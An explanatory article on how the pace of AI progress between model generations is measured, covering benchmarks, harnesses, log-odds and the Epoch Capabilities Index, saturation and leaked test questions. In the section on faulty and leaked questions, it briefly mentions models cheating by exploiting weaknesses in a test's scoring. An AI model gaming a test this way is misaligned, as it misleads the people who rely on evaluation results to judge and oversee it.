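# How fast AI capabilities improve from one generation of systems to the next, and how the pace is measured

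## What a generation is and what it means to measure pace

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which new AI systems improve on the ones they replace. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest general-purpose systems and release successors within months. A generation is a new system from one of these companies that succeeds an earlier one, whether or not the company rebuilt it from scratch. Almost every release comes with higher test scores than its predecessor, yet Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* opens with the complaint that nobody knows how quickly AI is improving. Models master each test soon after it appears, so testers move on to a harder one, and scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

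### How developers build a system

Each system is built around a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model an enormous body of text and code, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the settings to make the token that actually followed more probable. After many such adjustments, the developers have a base model. It is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant, and may well follow a question with more questions.

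Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high scores. "Reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, learn much of that skill at this stage.

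In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes the two stages as creation, in which pretraining produces the abilities, and elicitation, in which prompting, finetuning or reinforcement learning draws them out. He calls this a simplified view and grants that new methods can blur the line between training phases. He also concedes that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capability without making the model any better at predicting text. Measuring the base model alone therefore leaves out a large part of the change, even though someone who fully accepts the division would look for progress mainly there.

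A finished model only turns input into output. To fix a bug in a program, for example, it needs other software, called a harness, that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps track of earlier work when the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once. The harness also supplies tools and instructions, so a score on any task that needs a harness measures the model and the harness together.

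### What a version number covers

For several years, OpenAI's version numbers roughly tracked the size of the pretraining run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new number up to GPT-4 meant a model about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 broke the pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that it took less computing power to pretrain than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

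Later version numbers are no easier to interpret. OpenAI published a chart of how well its base models predict text and code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the chart, although almost three years separate them, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close. A reader going by the version numbers would expect a large difference in both cases. The systems did differ a great deal in use, but most of that difference did not come from the base model.

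Even a single name can refer to different models at different times. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* tentatively concluded, from outside the company, that the "o3" OpenAI showed in December 2024 was not the same model as the "o3" it released the following April. Its leading guess for the coming GPT-5 was a base model of GPT-4.5's size with more post-training, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate. Even well-informed outside specialists can get a model's ancestry wrong, because laboratories seldom publish it.

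A single generation can also include several models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* lists four variants of GPT-5: GPT-5, Mini, Nano and Pro. They differ in speed, cost and the amount of computation they use to answer. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reported that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by methods similar to those for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and sold them as the efficient members of the family. Google dropped its "Pro" and "Flash" labels with Gemini 4 and now uses Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which differ in that Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

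A new model name may mean a new base model, more post-training on an old one, a smaller or larger size, or a change in what the model will refuse to do. Comparing the small model of one generation with the large model of the next mixes progress between generations with the effect of size. To avoid this, researchers usually compare models of the same tier or take the best model that a laboratory had at each date.

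### Choices behind a comparison

"The best model a laboratory had" is ambiguous, because laboratories use models internally before releasing them, and some they never release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal work in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October of that year. Leaving such models out can change the apparent trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models alone allow an interpretation of the recent pace that the internal models rule out. Public models are the right choice for measuring what customers can use, but they give a late and incomplete picture of what a laboratory can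 build.

A chart that includes unreleased models needs a date other than release, normally the date training ended. A model's release can come months after that, and the delay varies because a company may hold a model back for safety tests or release one quickly because a rival has just launched. If delays grow, progress measured by release dates looks slower than it was inside the company.

A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much reasoning it does before it answers. One model at six settings can produce six scores. The chart on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins such scores with a line to show that they belong to one model and not to six generations. Smaller details of testing matter too. For one coding comparison between GPT-5 and the older o3, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* notes that the company left out 23 of the 500 problems because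 they did not run reliably on its systems, and gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt about checking its solutions. OpenAI reports that the same prompt did not help o3. That is a fair reason to treat the models differently, but it still means they were tested under slightly different conditions.

The harness can matter more than all of this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting and 17.5% at the "low" setting. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, its best score was 99.9%, and it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting.

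ARC Prize treats these as answers to separate questions: how models from different companies compare under one minimal interface, and how well a model does with the features its own maker designed for it. Either can be used to compare generations if both models are tested the same way. Many news outlets instead compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the higher score came from the Provider Adapter and the lower one from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Part of the difference therefore came from the harnesses rather than the models. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6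 Sol's own score.

### Level, gap, rate and acceleration

People discussing pace often confuse four quantities. The level is how capable a system is on a given date. The gap is the difference in level between two generations. The rate is the gap divided by the time between the two generations, usually expressed per year. Acceleration is a change in the rate, and researchers often express it as an acceleration factor, which is the later rate divided by the earlier one.

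A hypothetical example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose one laboratory releases five generations, and each gets a score on a trustworthy scale.

| Generation | Month of release | Score | Gap from predecessor | Rate (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| B | 12 | 112 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 20 | 122 | 10 | 15 |
| D | 24 | 128 | 6 | 18 |
| E | 27 | 133 | 5 | 20 |

Each generation gains fewer points than the one before, so a customer who upgrades every time notices less and less improvement and could reasonably call the new models disappointing. Yet the yearly rate has risen by two thirds, because the releases come closer together. The opposite can also happen. If a laboratory releases nothing for two years and then gains 20 points, it has made a bigger jump than any in the table, but at a rate of only 10 points a year.

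The acceleration factor depends on where the analyst splits the earlier period from the later one. Dividing the last rate by the first gives 20/12, or about 1.7. Dividing the rate for the final fifteen months by the rate for the first year gives 16.8/12, or 1.4.

Short intervals also magnify errors. If generation E's score is off by two points in either direction, the final rate could be anywhere from 12 to 28 points a year, a range that includes both no acceleration and more than a doubling. The same error in generation B's score would move the first rate only between 10 and 14. The choice of dates also affects the rate. Suppose the laboratory finished training B in month 11 and C in month 16, but did not release C until month 20. The ten-point gain from B to C would then work out to 15 points a year using release dates and 24 using training dates.

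Closely spaced releases are now normal. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counted twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year. That count overstates the number of generations because it includes size tiers, but it still shows why the size of the latest step alone is a poor guide to speed.

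### Why capability has no natural unit

The table assumed that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, which no existing test guarantees. When a model goes from 40% to 60% on a test of 100 questions, it has answered twenty more correctly. A small improvement is enough if those twenty are all only slightly harder than the questions it could already answer, but a large one is needed if they range from fairly hard to extremely hard. The gap between the scores also depends on which other questions are on the test. If twenty very easy questions were added, the scores would become 50% and 67%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 17.

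Tests also become less able to distinguish between models near the top of the scoring range. Around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Models bunch together below that limit however much their abilities differ. A harder test separates them again, but its scores are not on the same scale as the old ones. Lee observes that the newer test is clearly harder, but nobody can easily say by how much.

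The same scores can show progress speeding up or slowing down, depending on the scale. If four hypothetical models, released a year apart, score 50%, 70%, 85% and 95% on one test, the yearly gains are 20, 15 and 10 percentage points, so progress is slowing. Statisticians often prefer the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers, because this scale does not squeeze together scores near 100%. On the log-odds scale, the models score 0, 0.85, 1.73 and 2.94. The yearly gains are about 0.85, 0.89 and 1.21, so progress is speeding up.

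Measuring progress by task length gives another curve. Suppose that each year a model family can complete tasks that take a skilled person twice as long as the year before. Its progress is steady when counted in doublings, but in hours it goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and the last year adds as much as all the earlier progress combined. Whether this is steady or explosive depends on whether the analyst is interested in difficulty or working time.

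Any such change of scale keeps the models in the same order, as long as higher scores stay higher. Comparing the sizes of improvements also requires equal steps, as on the Celsius scale, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. An acceleration factor requires equal steps but not a true zero, so doubling every score or adding 100 to each leaves it unchanged, while stretching one end of the scale changes it. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another requires a true zero as well, and nobody has established one for capability in general.

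Claims about acceleration can still be meaningful. A change of pace is harder to dismiss when it appears on several scales that do not share tasks or modelling assumptions. Narrower questions can also be answered in real units, such as the cost in dollars of solving a given problem.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study the pace of progress in several ways. They give successive models the same test to see how well each does on a fixed set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single score per model. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting unseen text. Efficiency studies estimate how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and technical records show which methods developers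 carried over from one generation to another. Outside reviewers with access to a laboratory can examine models that are unavailable to the public. Observations of real work and reports from staff provide evidence on whether better scores lead to more finished work.

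## Giving successive models from one lab the same test

The simplest way to compare generations is to run every model on the same questions. If the instructions, tools and scoring method also stay the same, any difference in score comes from the models or from chance. Collecting the scores companies published at each launch is easier, but those come from different dates and test conditions. Retesting works only while the old models are still available. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) chose OpenAI's models for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* because they could still reliably use all four they wanted to test.

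### Two scoring rules for the same answers

The benchmark has 615 questions drawn from 238 business-school cases in eighteen disciplines. In one, the model has to value a luxury carmaker, and in another it has to decide whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who clashes with its collaborative culture. Each case comes with a solution written for instructors, which the researchers turned into a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. Each model read the case and the question once, without tools, and wrote an answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every generation's answers, marking each point on the checklist as met or missed.

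The Standard score is the average share of the checklist that an answer satisfies. It rose by 23.3 percentage points in about two years.

| Model | Standard score | Gain from predecessor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 16.8 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 2.3 |

The Complete Answer score is stricter, because it counts only answers that satisfy the whole checklist. It rose from 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6% for GPT-5.4.

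One way to compare the last model with the first is by their odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-4 Turbo, the first model, met 63.9% of the checklist and missed 36.1%, so its odds were 0.639/0.361, or 1.77. GPT-5.4, the last, had odds of 0.872/0.128, or 6.81, about 3.85 times as high. When the same answers are marked only as complete or incomplete, the odds rise from 0.132/0.868, or 0.152, to 0.476/0.524, or 0.908, a factor of about 6.0.

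Stricter marking enlarges the factor because a complete answer needs several successes at once. Suppose a question has five checklist points and a model meets each independently with the same probability. At 63.9% per point, it meets all five 11% of the time, and at 87.2% it does so 50% of the time, close to the observed results. If failures are counted instead, stricter marking shows the smaller change, because the share of missed points fell by a factor of 2.8 and the share of incomplete answers by a factor of 1.7. The share of complete answers is more relevant to someone who wants to know how often an answer needs no additions, while the share of points met is more relevant to someone who wants a good first draft.

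Both scores rose more slowly in the latest step, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with gains of 2.3 points under partial credit and 1.1 points on complete answers. Patel and colleagues attribute this to scores nearing the ceiling. That is plausible for the Standard score, which had reached 87%, but less so for the Complete Answer score, which was still below 50%. The checklist points that models still miss may be ones that a sensible expert would also leave out, in which case the practical ceiling is well below 100%. Recent training may also have concentrated on other skills. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% on the same questions, while the earlier and much smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. The researchers tentatively conclude that training for software engineering does not necessarily help with this kind of work.

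The models improved at more than arithmetic between 2024 and 2026. Partial-credit scores rose by 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 on the rest, while the share of complete answers rose by 30.4 points on numerical questions and 36.2 on the rest.

An AI judge is a weak point in any such study. When Patel and colleagues regraded three companies' models with three different judges, the overall ranking never changed, although the judges agreed only moderately on single questions. On ten answers that three people each marked independently, the automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human ones. The checklist also doesn't penalise false or irrelevant material, so a generation could gain points just by writing more. The 23-point gain is too large to be mostly an artefact of the grading, but a 2-point gain might be.

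### What growth in odds means

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) uses odds as its main measure. The researchers, some of whom work at Google, first gave several companies' models parts of a standard human intelligence test. Most models scored above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory and below the 1st on visual reasoning, so the test could hardly measure change at either end. The researchers then built their own test, the AIQ Benchmark, which has nine subtests and 428 questions. Its memory tasks use sequences of up to 1,600 digits or letters, compared with a maximum of nine in the human versions.

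They ran six Gemini models on it and fitted a statistical model of the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* + *s* + *q*

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *a* is a constant, and *b* depends on which Gemini model is answering. The terms *s* and *q* account for differences in difficulty between subtests and between individual questions. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the oldest model, *b* is zero by definition. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest, *b* is 3.95, which gives an odds ratio of *e*^3.95, or about 52 (95% confidence interval 27 to 101).

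A 52-fold increase in odds would raise a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 98%, or from 10% to 85%, so it does not mean that the model is 52 times as capable. The ratio also depends on the statistical method. The published accuracies correspond to 284 correct answers out of 428 for the oldest model and 406 for the newest, which makes the pooled odds only about 9 times as high. Both figures are valid, but the 52 applies to a single question of given difficulty, while the 9 comes from combining questions that are easy for every model with questions that are hard for every model, which always pulls an odds ratio towards 1. The 52 is therefore not comparable with the 3.85 from the business cases, which is a pooled figure.

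Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the growth in odds as "near-exponential" and the gains as progressively larger. However, their six models alternate between Google's smaller Flash tier and larger Pro tier, so they are not six generations in the usual sense. Comparing models within each tier shows the pace more clearly. The table lists each model's odds relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Gemini series | Flash | Pro |
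|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 5.4 | 10.2 |
| 3.0 (Flash), 3.1 (Pro) | 32.0 | 51.9 |

Each new series multiplied the odds by between five and six in both tiers. This growth is exponential, so on the log-odds scale each generation adds an equal step, with no acceleration. The statistical model uses only the order of the releases, not the time between them, so it gives no rate per year.

The averages conceal large differences between skills. One subtest describes balanced scales in words and asks what would balance another scale, while a second poses the same kind of algebra problem in pictures. Over the six models, accuracy rose from 46% to 97% on the worded version. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% on that version but only 69% on the picture version, which also ended at 97%. Progress was slower in anomaly detection, where the model must notice what is missing from an image. Accuracy there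 stayed at 53% through Gemini 2.5 Flash and ended at 80%. OpenAI's models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, showed a similar imbalance in visual reasoning.

The authors think the lag reflects a basic limitation in how such models process images, one that more scale and training may not remove. Their newest results weaken that interpretation. By Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap between scores on algebra questions posed in words and in pictures had closed, and the anomaly detection score had risen 26 points. The uncertainty is wide because each algebra subtest has 39 questions and anomaly detection has 49, but the pattern looks more like a delay of a generation or two than a fixed limit.

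### How fast a model improves during a task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent improves its work in a set time, whereas most tests record only the final answer. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools. The 134 tasks include repairing large programs, reconstructing a published physics analysis and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The agent can test its work freely in its own workspace. It can also submit attempts to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments that the agent can use in its next attempt.

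To compare generations, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which all the models started with similarly low scores, averaging around 7 out of 100. They ran each model three times on each task and defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours. Similar starting scores make it less likely that a newer model wins just because it already knew more of the answer.

Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. That implies a doubling every 74 days. The published estimate is about three months, based on a line fitted through the two leading models at each release date, including those of other companies. Over a year, a doubling every 74 days would produce about 31-fold growth, compared with about 16-fold for a doubling every 91 days. The fitted estimate is the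 better guide to the trend because it depends less on any single model's performance, though the series covers well under a year.

Neither rate can continue for long on this scale. An agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93, so the gain could grow eightfold again only if GPT-5.5 had gained fewer than 12 points. The eightfold figure is also imprecise, because GPT-5-Codex's gain was so small that a one-point error in it would change the ratio considerably.

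The choice of two hours affects the comparison too. Zhu and colleagues found that average scores over all tasks closely followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

where *t* is the time spent, *S*max is the score that the model would eventually approach, *t*mid is the time it needs to reach half of that, and β sets how steeply the curve climbs. Two quite different curves can cross at two hours. With β equal to 1, a model with a ceiling of 40 and a midpoint of two hours scores 20 at that moment, and so does a model with a ceiling of 80 and a midpoint of six hours. After twelve hours the first has 34 points and the second 53. A two-hour test rates them equal.

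"Learning speed" may also be too generous a name. Newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they weren't just trying more often, but better judgement or general skill could produce the same result without learning. To test for learning over longer periods, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 either twelve uninterrupted hours or six separate two-hour attempts, with no memory of one another, on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't show what produces the gains within the first two hours.

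The business cases and these longer tasks suggest very different rates of progress at OpenAI over overlapping periods. Its models gained 2.3 points at analysing business cases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but became eight times as fast at improving their work with feedback between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. Part of the difference comes from the units, and part from the fact that scores on the business cases were already near the maximum, while the longer tasks left much more room for improvement. But much of the difference is probably real, because companies have recently put great effort into training models to work as agents.

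### Saturation

Top scores on most of the AIQ Benchmark were already at or near the maximum when it was published. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on all four memory subtests, 99.5% on vocabulary and 97% on both kinds of algebra. The vocabulary questions, 43% of the total, were about equally easy for the models however rare the word was. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues accept that the current questions are unlikely to detect change in future generations of models.

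FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, shows how quickly models can reach near-perfect scores on even a very hard test. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated, and Epoch AI agreed.

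The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early models may have lost credit for correct answers, but that cannot account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had a wrong answer key and the best model of 2025 had solved every one of them correctly, its true score would still have been only around half.

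Converting scores to odds no longer helps once a test is saturated. With 43 problems, one mistake gives odds of 42 to 1 and two mistakes give odds of 20.5 to 1, so a single problem roughly doubles a model's apparent ability. With no mistakes, the odds are infinite. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and after that the tier could show only that a new model was at least roughly as good. Models that solve nothing are also indistinguishable from one another. Tier 4 could therefore separate generations for only a little over a year, while their abilities lay between those extremes.

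Researchers can write a harder test, which starts a new scale, or combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single scale. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is one published scorecard that combines tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 65 in November 2026.

### Faulty and leaked questions

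SWE-bench Verified was for some time the usual test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real faults in published software, and a model solves one if its repair passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and announced in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which rates the benchmark as flawed, reports OpenAI's findings that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that reject correct repairs, and that some of the benchmark's problems were in leading models' training data.

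That percentage corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that repaired everything properly could score as low as 84%. To score well above that, it would have to guess or remember which of several correct repairs the checks happen to accept.

These two defects distort the comparison between generations in opposite directions. Faulty checks hold back the strongest models most, and make progress appear to slow down before it has. Leaks favour newer models, whose training data is more recent and more likely to contain the questions along with discussions of the answers, so they make progress look faster. When both are present, nobody can tell from the scores alone which effect is larger. (Leaks are distinct from cheating, in which a model exploits a weakness in the scoring while it takes the test.)

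Test designers can partly guard against questions leaking into training data. Galatzer-Levy's team generated new questions by computer. Patel and colleagues used cases that publishers license to schools, and found no copies of them in several large public collections of training text, although outsiders cannot check the AI companies' private collections. Related information can leak even when the question itself does not. Models averaged 85.9% on questions about the finances of real firms and 70.9% on questions about invented firms. The researchers suspect that the models had read about the real firms in company filings and the press.

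### The harness

The limits that a harness sets can matter almost as much as a new generation. Zhu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, letting it keep either 200,000 or a million tokens of text in view. After two hours, it scored 5.8 points higher with the larger limit. On the full set of 134 tasks, GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 7.1 points, also after two hours.

The effect is greater on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the one that preserves its reasoning. ARC Prize calibrated the difficulty with human volunteers, and people can solve all of the games. A player has to explore each game, find out how it works and infer the goal. A player who forgets what earlier moves revealed has to discover it again, so preserving reasoning should help a lot. TNW reported that, on the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the one that preserves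 its reasoning also used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

Even within one harness, equal effort settings do not mean equal cost. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at the maximum setting cost about $26,000. Its run at the medium setting cost about $48,000 because the model needed many more moves, and it scored only 38.6%. Comparing generations at the same setting may therefore lead to a different conclusion from comparing them on the same budget.

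A change of harness can reverse the order of two models. On the public leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran Sol with its two memory settings switched on and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also reported that Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted such general-purpose settings. He acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when companies use different ones, but considered it tolerable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

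These figures allow two estimates of how much of the much-quoted 92-point rise, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 99.9%, came from the new generation. In the Standard harness, the two models are 55 points apart. If both keep their reasoning, the gap is about 62 points, from 38.3% to 99.9%. The second estimate is rougher. OpenAI said that its settings had tripled Sol's score, which implies a starting point near 13% rather than 7.8%, so its run probably differed from the leaderboard's in more than the two settings. Still, the estimates are close, and both show a very large improvement, though about 30 to 40 points smaller than the headline figure.

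## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Models reach near-perfect scores on benchmarks so quickly that no single benchmark can compare them across several generations. In results that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4 solved 92% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only 1% of those in a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. GPT-5 solved 87% of the mock AIME problems and 25% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers. Averaging each model's available scores does not help, because a model tested only on hard benchmarks would get a misleadingly low average.

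Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so the same score counts for more on a harder test. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

### The model behind the index

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

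1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, a model with a capability of 142 should score 23%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 158 should score 77%. Raising capability another eight points, to 166, would add only about 15 percentage points to the score, because the benchmark is beginning to saturate. On the log-odds scale the formula is linear, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*), so each extra point of capability adds the same amount, *a*, to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark.

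A benchmark's slope reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks distinguish well between models of similar ability, but at the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the best models pass through ARC-AGI's useful range in less than a year.

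Overlapping results make it possible to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.15. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 90% on it, which puts the newer model ln(9)/0.15, or 14.6 points, higher. The newer model also scores 20% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 9.2 points above the newer model's capability. The newest model scores 70% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 5.6 points above that difficulty and almost 30 points ahead of the old model, although the two models have no benchmark in common. Once other benchmarks have fixed the distance between two models, a benchmark's slope is the difference in their log-odds on it divided by that distance.

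Real scores never agree this neatly, so Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and allows each benchmark its own amount of random noise. This produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model. The published score is the average of that range, with a 90% interval around it. A model qualifies only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about its capability. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this version of the calculation was adopted partly because its uncertainty estimates are better justified.

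The fit doesn't use a model's release date, its maker or the computing power behind it, so a straight-line rise in the best scores over time would be a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

### What the scale permits

Test results alone cannot fix the zero of the scale or the size of a point. If every capability and difficulty is multiplied by *k* and increased by *s*, and every slope is divided by *k*, then

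(*a*/*k*)((*kC* + *s*) − (*kD* + *s*)) = *a*(*C* − *D*)

and every predicted score stays the same. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 166 means that a model is ahead of GPT-5 by four fifths of the distance between those two.

The framework behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that Google DeepMind funded. Unlike the ECI, the paper sets zero at the difficulty of an older test of common sense. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 66% more. On the ECI, the same models score about 126 and 150, a difference of 19%. Each scale's zero is arbitrary, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

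Growth rates on the two scales can still be compared. One unit on the older scale equals about 24 ECI points, judging by the two models that anchor the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that growth almost doubled, from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 after it, or from about 8.4 to 16.4 ECI points a year.

Converting the scores into time horizons would change that ratio, because equal gains in score multiply the horizon by the same factor. According to a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, a gain of 14 ECI points a year multiplies the horizon by almost nine every year.

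The justification for treating ECI points as equal steps depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well, so the data do not show which shape is correct. A gradual stretch of the scale would also be hard to notice, because the fit could absorb much of it by giving lower slopes to the benchmarks in the stretched region. Benchmarks that cover a wide range of capability, such as WeirdML, limit how much the fit can absorb but do not eliminate the problem. Small differences between growth rates therefore deserve little weight, although only a considerable distortion could produce an apparent doubling of the growth rate.

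### OpenAI's generations on one scale

Epoch AI's table of scores uses its data from 1 September 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166. The two sources can be used together to compare OpenAI's three numbered generations.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gap from predecessor | Rate (points per year) |
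|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 23.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 16 | 15 |

The score rose by a third less from GPT-5 to Astra than from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it did so in 13 months instead of 29, so the yearly rate of improvement was about 50% higher. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could be anywhere from about 8 to 12 points a year. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra is above that whole range.

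Scores rose by an average of 9.9 points a year, but the pace was very uneven. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released fourteen months after GPT-4, scored only 2.6 points higher. The reasoning model o1 came seven months later and scored another 13.9 points higher, a gain of more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

OpenAI's rate of improvement since GPT-5 depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, which implies 16.5 points a year from GPT-5. Pro models use more computation than standard ones, though, and the standard GPT-5.5's score of 158.7 implies 12.2 points a year. Measuring from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, also gives 12 points a year, and measuring to Astra gives 15. Comparing GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro seems fairest, but the result depends on the date used for GPT-5 Pro. The rate is 21 points a year if GPT-5 Pro dates from October 2025, as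 in the table, and 16 if it dates from August, when OpenAI launched the GPT-5 family.

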